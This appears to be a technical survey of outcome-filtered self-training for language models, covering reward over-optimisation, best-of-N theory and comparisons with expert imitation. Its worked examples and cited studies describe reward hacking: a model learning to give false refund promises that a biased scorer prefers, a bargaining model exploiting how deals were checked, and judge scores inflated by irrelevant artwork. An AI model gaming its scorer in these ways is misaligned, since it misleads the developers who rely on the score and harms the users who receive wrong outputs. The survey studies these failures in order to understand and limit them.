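Repeated rounds multiply the effect. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the best of four outputs, the model fits the selected outputs perfectly, and the developers repeat the process with the new model and the same scoring method. The chance that a selected output falls below position *u* is u^4 after one round and (u^4)^4 = u^16 after two. Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and five rounds to one round of best-of-1,024.

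### A scorer that cannot see some errors

These results show that training raises the scorer's acceptance rate. They don't involve the true outcome, and the effect on quality depends on what the scorer accepts.

In an invented example, a model's outputs are 50% right, 30% visibly wrong and 20% wrong in a way that the scorer misses. The scorer is blind, meaning that it treats these hidden errors exactly like right outputs, and it accepts 90% of both but only 10% of visible errors. After each round of training, the model's outputs match the distribution of accepted outputs exactly.

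| Type of output | Share before | Chance of acceptance | Product | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 68% |
| Visibly wrong | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Wrong in a hidden way | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 27% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.66 | 100% |

The filter's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, is 0.45/0.66, or 68%. If the new model fits the accepted outputs perfectly, 68% of its outputs will also be right.

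Further rounds remove the remaining visible errors, but hidden errors and right outputs have the same chance of acceptance, so their ratio stays at 2 to 5. In the limit, 71% of outputs are right and 29% contain hidden errors. Training has made the model better, since wrong outputs have fallen from 50% to 29%. But hidden errors have risen from 20% of all outputs to 29%, and they are now the only errors left. Someone who had learned to distrust the model because of its visible mistakes would now have less warning.

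More rounds with the same scorer don't change this minimum level of error. The acceptance rate levels off at 90%.

### When the scorer prefers the errors

Now suppose the scorer always accepts hidden errors and still accepts 90% of right outputs. This could happen when a wrong answer is more satisfying than a right one. For example, a simulated customer may accept every false promise of a refund but sometimes leave unhappy after an honest refusal. The table compares this biased scorer with the blind one. "Accepted" is the share of the current model's outputs that the scorer would accept.

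| Rounds of training | Blind: right | Blind: hidden errors | Blind: accepted | Biased: right | Biased: hidden errors | Biased: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 27.3% | 86.4% | 66.2% | 29.4% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 28.4% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 32.9% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 90.0% | 64.5% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 40.4% | 94.0% |
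| 10 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 90.0% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 97.7% |

Under the biased scorer, the share of right outputs peaks near 67% in round two, then falls below its starting level of 50% by round nine. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so developers who watched only the score would see steady progress even as the model learned to game it.

The formula for the filtered distribution explains the timing of the peak. Each round multiplies the share of right outputs by 0.9/Z, where 0.9 is their chance of being accepted and Z is the average chance for all outputs. Early on, visible errors keep the average below 0.9, so the share of right outputs grows. After two rounds, the visible errors are almost gone and the average is 0.929, which is higher than the chance for right outputs, so their share shrinks.

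The acceptance rate, by contrast, cannot fall if the model fits the accepted outputs perfectly. Training then raises the rate by the variance of the outputs' acceptance chances divided by Z, the acceptance rate before training, and a variance is never negative. The rate stops rising only when every output the model still writes has the same chance of acceptance.

After *t* rounds, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times a^t, where a is its chance of acceptance. In the long run the model writes only the outputs with the highest chance of acceptance, so whether the scorer accepts right outputs more often than hidden errors matters more than its overall accuracy. Scorers with similar accuracy can therefore lead to completely different results after many rounds. On the first batch of outputs, the blind scorer is correct 74% of the time and the biased one 72%.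 A third scorer that accepted 80% of hidden errors would be correct 76% of the time, and the share of right outputs would climb towards 100%.

The more strongly the scorer favours hidden errors, the faster they overtake right outputs. If the scorer accepted 91% of hidden errors and 90% of right outputs, hidden errors would take 83 rounds to overtake right outputs, compared with nine if it accepted every hidden error. A developer who stops after two or three rounds might never notice such a slight bias.

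### What a perfect fit leaves out

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a theory of filtered fine-tuning has to include the number of training examples. If the checker were always right and the model fit the filtered data perfectly, one round would remove every wrong answer, however weak the starting model was. Real models train on limited data, and they improve gradually and then stop.

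With limited data there is a feedback loop, because a better model gets more of its answers accepted and so has more examples to learn from. Without a small correction term, the guarantee of Liu and colleagues for the next round is:

next success rate ≥ 1 − γ − k / √(current success rate)

Here γ is the largest share of questions on which the model may do much worse than its average, and *k* shrinks as developers sample more questions. With invented values of γ = 0.05 and *k* = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed to reach at least 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three. The guaranteed minimum then levels off just above 71%. A model that starts below about 5% gets no useful guarantee, because too few of its answers pass.

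The theory applies to tasks with a reliable check for correctness. If the scorer also accepts answers with hidden errors, those answers join the growing set of training examples, and repeated training reinforces the errors along with the correct answers.

A drop in test results does not by itself show that a model has learned to exploit its scorer, because limited data can also make a later round worse. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, performance on the training problems kept rising, but results on new coding problems fell in the second round. They suspect overfitting, since the coding set had only 2,342 problems, compared with 7,500 in the mathematics set. Extra rounds did help in mathematics, where three ordinary rounds reached 41.9% accuracy and a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%.

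### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the standard measurement of how true reward rises and then falls as optimisation against a proxy increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They optimised the outputs of GPT-3 series models against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and checked the results against the gold score. They did not test filtered fine-tuning.

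The gold reward first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

Best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the damage, and their values differ between methods. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

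Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy trained on answers of ordinary length may learn that longer is better and go on rewarding length after it stops helping. In the worked example, the decline instead comes from a bias that the scorer had from the start,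 and its acceptance rates never change.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how much harm selection has done. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. In the worked example, a model that wrote only right outputs would be 0.69 nats from the starting point, one that wrote only hidden errors would be 1.61 nats away, and best-of-16 is 1.84 nats away. A limit on divergence restricts only how far the model moves, so a limit loose enough to allow best-of-16 would also allow a model that wrote only hidden errors.

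An important limitation is that the experiment's "true" reward was itself a model's score. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two reward models and leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and the curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much selection the data can support

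Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of outputs as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence the model is allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data, *K* limits the gain in quality. For best-of-4 the limit is 1.13 standard deviations, and selecting with a perfect scorer would gain 1.03. For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92, and the gain with a perfect scorer would be 1.77.

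Beyond a certain point, the amount of data limits the gain. Extra selection cannot raise that limit, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence allowed should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing less divergence gives up some of the possible gain, and allowing more risks optimising the proxy's errors.

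They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They selected outputs with best-of-N and with a method that shifts probability towards high scorers. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in the earlier experiment, the gold standard was a model, not a group of people. The formula also gives only a ceiling, which levels off, and does not predict how far the true reward falls when selection goes too far.

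### Is best-of-N a good way to use a flawed scorer?

Two theoretical papers that share an author, Adam Block, reach different conclusions. Both study how far the output chosen by best-of-N, without any fine-tuning, falls short of what a good comparison model would write.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the scorer's error by squaring the difference between its score and the true reward and averaging over the model's usual outputs. If ε is the square root of that average, then the shortfall in expected true reward, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most:

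C/N + ε × √N

*C* measures how much more probable the comparison model's outputs are under that model than under the one being sampled. As N grows, the batch is more likely to contain a good output, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to contain one that the scorer badly overrates, which increases the second. Huang and colleagues prove that the second term does grow with N in the worst case, so a large enough N always risks gaming the score.

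A scorer with a small average error can still badly overrate a few outputs, and selecting from a larger batch makes it more likely that one of them is chosen. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error, ε, is 0.01. One output in 100 could be overrated by 0.1, and a batch of 100 would contain at least one such output 63% of the time. With the same ε, one output in 10,000 could instead be overrated by a full point. A batch of 16 would almost never contain such an output, but a batch of 10,000 would contain at least one 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 selection would then probably choose it.

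Even the best choice of N leaves a worst-case shortfall of about ε^(2/3), while an ideal method leaves about ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues therefore call best-of-N suboptimal and propose a more cautious method that discounts high scores on improbable outputs. In one of their tests, on grade-school mathematics, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, but it did not fall under the cautious method.

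*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by changing two measurements. It measures the scorer's error by how often the scorer puts two typical outputs in the wrong order, and it judges the result by its win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats an ordinary output from the same model, with ties counted as half. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that only sample and score outputs.

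The results differ because expected reward depends on how much better one reply is than another, while win rate depends only on which is better. If ordinary replies are worth 0.50, a reply worth 0.49 and a reply worth 0 both lose nearly every comparison, but the second lowers expected reward by fifty times as much. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare outputs with large differences in reward. N must be large to find the rare good outputs, but a large N also finds rare outputs that are overrated. Under win rate, an exceptionally good output counts for no more than one slightly better than ordinary, so there is less reason to use such a large N.

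Sriraman and Block argue that their measures are closer to practice. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output best-of-N selects. This is a good argument when people can only say which of two replies they prefer. It is weaker when a rare output could do harm that far outweighs the benefit of an ordinary good output, because that harm counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate. If the reward is either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward agree up to a constant, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N optimal.

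They also agree that too large an N leads to gaming of the score. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from the scorer's errors grows roughly in proportion to N. They propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. No output then becomes much more than M times as likely as before, however many the developer draws. The developer still has to choose M, just as best-of-N requires choosing N, which methods such as HedgeTune try to do.

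Both papers analyse a single selection from an unchanged model, but fine-tuning on the winners makes the effective N grow with every round. If a developer picks the best of 10 outputs, fits the model to them perfectly and does this for four rounds with the same scores, the result is equivalent to best-of-10,000. Real fine-tuning fits less well, so the effective N grows more slowly, but using few candidates per round doesn't protect against over-optimisation if the rounds continue.

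## When does it do better than imitating experts?

Outcome-filtered self-training teaches a model which of its own outputs worked, but it can only select from what the model already writes. An expert's example can include a step the model would never have written. In the studies that tried both, mostly from 2023 and 2024, self-training did better in mathematics and programming, imitation did better in role-played social situations, and the two were about equal in bargaining. The models in these studies are far weaker than current ones, so the reasons for the differences are more useful than the scores.

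### Mathematics and programming

Singh and colleagues made the clearest comparison in 2023 with ReST-EM, their version of filtered fine-tuning. They had Google's PaLM 2 models generate solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, and to the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept the solutions that matched an answer key or passed a set of tests, then trained the models on them. This did substantially better than training on human-written solutions, especially for the largest model. ReST-EM improved accuracy on new MATH problems by 5.94% for PaLM 2-S and 6.34% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

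This first comparison was uneven because each problem usually had one human solution, while the filter could keep up to ten of the model's. Singh and colleagues therefore trained two versions of the model on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems it had solved at least once. One version learned from a single human solution to each problem, and the other from a single correct model-written solution, picked at random. The version trained on the model's own solutions still did better. Using several solutions per problem and three rounds of training raised accuracy further.

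The amount of data therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the matched test left out about 2,500 problems that the model had never solved, which are the ones where it had the most to learn from human solutions.

Singh and colleagues suggest that self-generated solutions work better than human-written ones because they are closer to what the model already tends to write. A person may skip steps or use an unfamiliar method, and fine-tuning then has to change the model's style as well as its choice of solution. Their next experiment, which trained the small PaLM 2-S on solutions written by the stronger PaLM 2-L, complicates this explanation. Training on one PaLM 2-L solution per problem worked better than training on the human-written solutions, and training on several per problem worked better than training on PaLM 2-S's own solutions. Singh and colleagues think this is probably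 because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the problems.

### An expert who knew too much

Imitation can also fail because the expert has information that the model lacks. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used filtered fine-tuning to train Mistral 7B to ask clarifying questions. The model had to answer everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, from people it knew nothing about. Each round of training went as follows.

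1. GPT-4, as the expert, read the request together with a full description of the person and wrote an ideal answer.
2. Mistral held ten conversations about the request, with up to three turns each, while another model played the person.
3. The researchers calculated how probable the ideal answer was, according to the original Mistral model, after each of the ten conversations. They kept the conversation that made it most probable.
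4. Mistral wrote its own answer at the end of that conversation, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on its questions and this answer.

For the training data, 500 requests and 100 invented people were each split in half, and each half of the requests was paired with one half of the people, which gave 25,000 combinations. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons on new requests and people. With about 300 comparisons, the margin of error is around five percentage points.

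The researchers then changed only step 4, fine-tuning on GPT-4's ideal answers but keeping the model's own questions. The win rate fell at first and then settled at 50%, which means the fine-tuned model did no better than the original. In one example, the user was Zara, an astrophysicist who had mentioned her research, her childhood in Croatia and her love of sailing. The model called her a writer and advised her to practise her interview answers with "your pet python, Nimbus". Neither writing nor a snake appeared in anything Zara had said or in her description.

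The training objective explains such inventions. GPT-4 wrote its answers from the person's full description, *u*, but the model saw only the request, *t*, and the conversation, *s*. Leaving aside the selection of conversations, a model that imitates the ideal answers, *g*, perfectly will learn:

p(g | t, s) = Σ p(u | s) × p_expert(g | t, u)

The sum runs over all the people who could have had that conversation. In effect, the model draws one of them at random and writes as if it had full information about that person. Suppose 30% of the scientists in the training data own a pet and the expert always mentions it. A perfect imitator would then mention a pet for 30% of scientists, whether or not they own one. Training on the model's own answers does not teach this habit, because the model wrote them from the conversation alone.

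Andukuri and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to inventions of this kind, but they give an example and no count. They also didn't test an expert who saw only the conversation and so had no hidden facts to include. The result is a reason to be careful about what information experts, including human ones, have when they write training examples. A doctor who writes example answers with a patient's full record open could teach a model the same habit.

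The version trained on ideal answers was the worse model, yet it scored slightly higher on the probability of the ideal answer, the measure the researchers used for filtering.

STaR-GATE still needs an expert, because GPT-4's answers decide which conversations to keep, but the expert need not be stronger than the model. When Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters filled every role, including the expert, it won 65% of comparisons after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the expert.

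Better questions account for only part of the 72% win rate. When the researchers had the original model write the answers to the trained model's conversations, its win rate reached 57% after two rounds and fell to 50% after three. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to use what the person said. A version fine-tuned on questions alone did worse with each round because it kept asking questions when it should have answered.

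### Role-played social situations

In *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), imitating an expert worked better than self-training. The researchers used a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 scored each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on highly rated conversations, either between two copies of GPT-4 (imitation) or between two copies of Mistral (self-training). For self-training, they kept the top fifth of conversations for each task.

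They tested the results with GPT-3.5 as the other character. GPT-4 rated conversations on all 90 tasks, and people rated 28 conversations on 14 hard tasks.

| Model | All tasks, rated by GPT-4 | 28 hard conversations, rated by GPT-4 | The same 28, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 5.07 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Self-training | 5.83 | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 7.27 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
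| Imitation, then self-training | 7.62 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

Imitating GPT-4 raised Mistral's score across all tasks by 2.20 points, as rated by GPT-4, while self-training raised it by 0.76. Self-training after imitation added another 0.35 and brought Mistral level with GPT-4. GPT-4 was much better than Mistral to begin with and, unlike the expert in STaR-GATE, worked from the same information as the student. Each copy of GPT-4 knew its own character's goal but not the other's, so its messages contained nothing that Mistral could not have known in the same position.

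The order of training also mattered. On the 28 hard conversations, imitation followed by self-training scored 5.71, compared with 3.92 for the reverse order. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the model trained by imitation produced better conversations for the filter to choose from.

GPT-4's ratings became less trustworthy as training went on. They exceeded people's ratings by 0.36 points for the untrained model and by 1.42 points for the best trained model. On the hard tasks, training closed 93% of the gap between Mistral and GPT-4 according to GPT-4's ratings, but only 59% according to people's ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 significantly overestimates models trained for these tasks.

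Imitation contributed more to this drift than self-training did. Imitation alone widened the difference to 1.27 points, while self-training alone widened it to 0.64, the same as for GPT-4's own conversations. The imitation data was also filtered using GPT-4's ratings, and a judge may also favour a model that has learned to write as the judge does. Using an expert's examples therefore does not protect against a flawed scorer if that scorer picks the examples.

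The human ratings don't show which training method was best. On the 28 conversations, the combined method's differences from imitation alone (p = 0.49) and from self-training alone (p = 0.21) could easily be chance. By GPT-4's ratings, adding self-training to imitation raised scores by 0.89 points on these 28 conversations but only 0.09 on a larger set of 140 covering the same hard tasks, so the small sample exaggerates the benefit.

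A successor paper, *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), casts more doubt on that benefit. It repeated the method with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o as the judge. Adding self-training to imitation lowered the goal score across all tasks from 7.80 to 7.36, but raised it slightly on the hard tasks, from 6.76 to 6.84. The average conversation also shortened from 14.4 turns to 10.8.

Yu and colleagues did much better by adding reinforcement learning after imitation. Their model scored 8.57 on all tasks and 7.81 on the hard ones. The main difference seems to be how they assigned credit. *SOTOPIA-π* filters whole conversations, so bad messages in successful ones get credit too. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the finished conversation and judge how much each message had contributed. They then trained a reward model to predict each judgement from the conversation up to that message.

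Their comparisons on the hard tasks support this explanation. Giving every message the whole conversation's score produced a result of 5.61, worse than imitation. Having GPT-4o judge each message without seeing what followed produced 6.69, about the same as imitation. Only judging with hindsight beat imitation, at 7.81. These experiments used reinforcement learning, so the numbers don't transfer to filtered fine-tuning, but both methods have the problem of crediting bad messages.

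Human ratings again rose less than the judge's. Between the self-trained model and the best reinforcement learning model, GPT-4o's rating rose by 0.97 points and people's by 0.48. Yu and colleagues argue that the model had not gamed the score, because the improvement held with five different partners and five different judges. The rise in human ratings is good evidence that the gain is partly real. However, judge models may share the same biases, and people's ratings rose only about half as much as GPT-4o's. The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which the reward left out. Its score for this, which is at best zero, fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61.

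### Bargaining

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) reused the 2017 bargaining game over books, hats and balls to test filtered fine-tuning on GPT-3.5. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds. In the standard version, each player tries to maximise their own points. In a cooperative version, both players receive the combined total.

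They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on expert games, using either 300 human-human games from the 2017 data or a similar number played by GPT-4. The table gives average scores with human partners.

| Training | Standard game | Cooperative game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-training only | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| Imitation of people | 4.8 | not tested |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 4.2 | 11.0 |
| Imitation of people, then self-training | 5.7 | not tested |
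| Imitation of GPT-4, then self-training | 5.8 | 11.7 |

Self-training alone did about as well as imitation, but it needed up to 5,000 simulated games, while imitation needed about 300 expert ones. Where experts are available, a small amount of their work can replace a lot of simulation.

Self-training after imitation added 0.7 to 1.6 points. This comparison favours self-training, because the table gives the best of three rounds and the scores were unstable. The model trained on GPT-4's standard games scored 5.8 with people after the second round of self-training and 3.6 after the third.

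The gains with human partners are more encouraging than the 2017 results, in which reinforcement learning raised scores against a simulated partner but not against people. But the model started from a very low level. Before training, it reached a deal in only 6.8% of games against itself, because it broke the rules or lost track of the items. After ten rounds of training, it reached a deal in 96.4% of these games and in 76.5% of standard games with people. By GPT-4's count, the share of its messages that misstated the player's own values, made impossible proposals or contradicted the agreement also fell from 27% to 6% in the standard game.

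Self-training failed when Liao and colleagues made the game strictly competitive, so one player's gain was the other's loss. To end a game, each player privately submits the items they expect to receive, and the deal counts if the two lists add up to everything on the table. The model learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own.

Suppose there are three books, and the players agree that A gets one and B gets two. A should submit one and B should submit two. If each submits the other's share instead, the total is still three, so two copies of the same model could make this mistake and still have their deal scored as valid. When a model that makes this mistake plays a person who submits the correct number, the total is no longer three, and in preliminary tests about 95% of games with people ended without a deal.

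Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to how few strictly competitive games ended in a deal. The filter therefore left few games to train on, and an odd strategy that happened to succeed could become dominant. Imitating human games would probably have prevented this, since people who misreport their own share don't reach deals with people who report it correctly.

### Customer service without expert examples

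Often nobody has collected expert conversations for the task. *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, JOSH, for this situation. An assistant calls software tools to help customers, simulated by GPT-4o, find restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The score depends on whether the assistant calls the right tool with the right details, which a program can check without a judge model.

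JOSH searches for good conversations instead of sampling complete ones. The assistant writes alternative messages at each turn, and the simulation follows up to eight conversations at once. When the assistant makes a correct call in one of them, the search drops the others and continues from there. The successful path becomes training data for filtered fine-tuning. The rejected alternatives along that path can also serve as bad examples for KTO, a preference optimisation method that trains on single outputs labelled good or bad.

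Before training, Llama 3 (8B) made every required call in 34% of conversations. After training on 926 simulated customers, it did so in 59% with KTO, 50% with filtered fine-tuning and 45% with reinforcement learning using PPO. When a different simulator, which drew on human transcripts, played the customers, the model scored 26% without training, 33% after filtered fine-tuning and 38% after KTO. KTO still did better than filtered fine-tuning, but the gains from both were less than half as large.

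Learning from failures reduced errors in the model's tool calls. After filtered fine-tuning, the model left out the departure station more often when a customer specified an arrival time, and its searches for trains by arrival time failed more often than before training. KTO largely corrected this, since its bad examples included incomplete calls.

Lattimer and colleagues did not train a model on expert conversations in their main comparison, so JOSH doesn't show that self-training beats imitation. It does show what self-training can add when a model has few better models to imitate. GPT-4o was among the strongest models at the time, and fine-tuning on its own filtered conversations raised its best result from 83.1% to 84.0%, a difference of four conversations in a test set of about 450. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved far more in one set-up, from 48% to 72%.

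### When to prefer each method

A model can't learn from its own successes until it has some. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 32 attempts per problem, as in ReST-EM's mathematics experiments, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will produce a usable example for 97% of problems. At a success rate of 1% the figure falls to 28%, and at 0.1% to only 3%. In the first round of the bargaining experiment, GPT-3.5 reached about 34 deals in 500 games, which gave at most 68 dialogues for training, but these were enough. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 (70B) had too few scoring games to start self-training.

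Imitation doesn't depend on the model's starting ability in this way, which is a strong reason to start with it. The best results in social role-play and bargaining all came from imitation followed by further training. Wang and colleagues expect self-training to matter most when expert data is unavailable or the model has surpassed the expert. A lab with the strongest model has no better model to copy, and may find it difficult or impossible to hire people who can outperform it.

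The scorer matters more as the model improves. A weak model makes many obvious mistakes, and even a crude scorer can filter them out. After that, further training depends on telling good outputs from very good ones, and at that stage GPT-4 and the human raters had begun to disagree about the role-played conversations. Unfiltered imitation has the advantage of needing no scorer, but its quality depends on the experts, whose mistakes and habits the model will copy.

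Imitating experts before self-training can also limit the loss of general knowledge. In *SOTOPIA-π*, self-training alone lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.2% to 43.5%, while imitation followed by self-training left it at 48.6%. Self-training doesn't always cause such a loss, however, and Singh and colleagues found no major decline on a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks after ReST-EM. They restarted each round from the original model. When they continued from the latest version instead, performance on a second programming test was substantially worse.

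### New ability or more reliable ability?

A filter can't select an output that the model never writes, so on a single prompt, training on the selected outputs can only make existing successes more frequent. New ability has to come either from generalisation, when training on solved problems changes how the model approaches unsolved ones, or from a search that finds better outputs than ordinary sampling. The tree search in the Hex program found much better moves than the network alone. Most language model methods sample several times instead, though JOSH's branching conversations are a modest form of search.

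Most of the evidence suggests that training makes the model more reliable. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L solved 41.9% of MATH problems with a single answer. The original model could reach 44.0% if it wrote 64 answers and gave the most common one. The original model's answers therefore already contained much of what the trained model did in one attempt. Training still has practical value, because writing one answer takes far less computation than writing 64. Choosing the most common answer also helped the trained model, which reached 48.8%.

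In bargaining, the improvement with people came almost entirely from completing more deals. The model had learned to follow the rules but showed little sign of having learned to negotiate. Liao and colleagues found no positive relationship between the number of training rounds and the score in standard games with people that ended in a deal (a correlation of −0.04). Even after ten rounds, only 49% of all standard games with people, or about 64% of those that ended in a deal, produced a division in which neither player's score could be raised without lowering the other's.

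Singh and colleagues measured how often at least one of *K* attempts solves a problem. The trained model did better than the original for every *K* they tried, although its advantage was usually largest for a single attempt. Training may have enabled the model to solve problems that were previously out of reach, or it may only have made rare successes more common. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 47%. The problem can then look newly solvable even though the original model could occasionally solve it. Only a very large number of attempts can distinguish the two explanations.

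In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied repeated training on a model's own text more generally. They continued pre-training OLMo-2 models on text the models had generated, using several kinds of prompts and data filtering. Naive repetition did not improve text prediction or performance on other tasks at any model size. They conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside information. In outcome-filtered self-training, that information comes from the scorer. An answer key or a set of unit tests contains knowledge the model lacked, and a judge model adds its own assessments.

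Repeated filtering can also make the candidates too similar for further filtering to help. In the standard bargaining game, dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words over successive rounds. In the cooperative game, they became longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, probably because sharing information raised the score. The loss of variety therefore depends on what the score rewards as well as on the method. ReST-EM's results with many attempts per problem suggest that its solutions stayed varied enough to be useful, possibly because it stopped after a few rounds and limited the number of solutions kept for each problem.

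## What have experiments with flawed scorers shown?

To measure the damage a flawed scorer does, researchers need tasks with answers they can verify, so most use programming, mathematics or logic puzzles. They weaken the scorer on purpose, or hide the answer key from it, and then test the trained model with a reliable check. Scorers with similar error rates can lead to very different results, as in the worked example of hidden errors. Some errors also affect filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differently.

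### Changing only the filter

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used filtered fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-14B to write complete video games from a one-paragraph brief. Each game has several files that must work together, so one broken script can stop it from running. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 111 working games. In each later round, the model wrote eight candidates per training brief and a filter kept up to two. The researchers then trained the original model afresh on the working games plus all the candidates accepted so far.

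The strict filter started each game in its engine and rejected it if the engine reported an error reading or loading its files. The test used 25 briefs from four types of game that were absent from training. The share of candidates that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2% over three rounds. Repeating the whole process with three random seeds gave an average of 43.7%.

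The lenient filter only opened and closed the project, which usually works even when the scripts are broken. It accepted 887 of the first 888 candidates, of which only 73 passed the strict filter. Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with the lenient filter, keeping the number of accepted candidates at 67, of which 54 were broken. The resulting model launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, so the first-round gain disappeared. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding 67 duplicates of the original working games lowered the rate to 5.6%.

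A clean launch is only a proxy, since a game can launch without matching its brief. According to a judge model not used in training, the number of candidates that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, so the improvement was partly real. But if both measures describe the same candidates, the share of launching games that followed the brief fell from 57% to 34%, which suggests the filter selected much more accurately for launching than for what a customer would want.

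Zhou and colleagues avoided training on the benchmark's own judge, a model that looks at the running game. In a separate test, they replaced plain coloured rectangles with artwork and left the code unchanged. The judge's art score rose to 1.8 times its earlier value, and randomly chosen pictures raised it as much as relevant ones.

Gains can also slow down when the checker is exact. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports that the first round of filtered self-training added 7.2 points on easier problems and 5.1 on harder ones, while the second added 1.9 and 2.8. A slowdown alone is therefore weak evidence that the scorer is flawed.

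### The price of a false acceptance

Programming problems allow finer measurement because researchers can mix correct and incorrect programs in any proportion. Zhou and colleagues applied filtered fine-tuning to Qwen3-4B, which solved 20.4% of 470 unseen problems before the training. They built five training sets of 1,300 programs each and varied only the precision, meaning the share of programs that were correct, by swapping correct programs for wrong ones. The table gives the average gain over 23 training seeds and the gain expected if gains were exactly proportional to precision.

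| Precision of the training set | Gain on unseen problems (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
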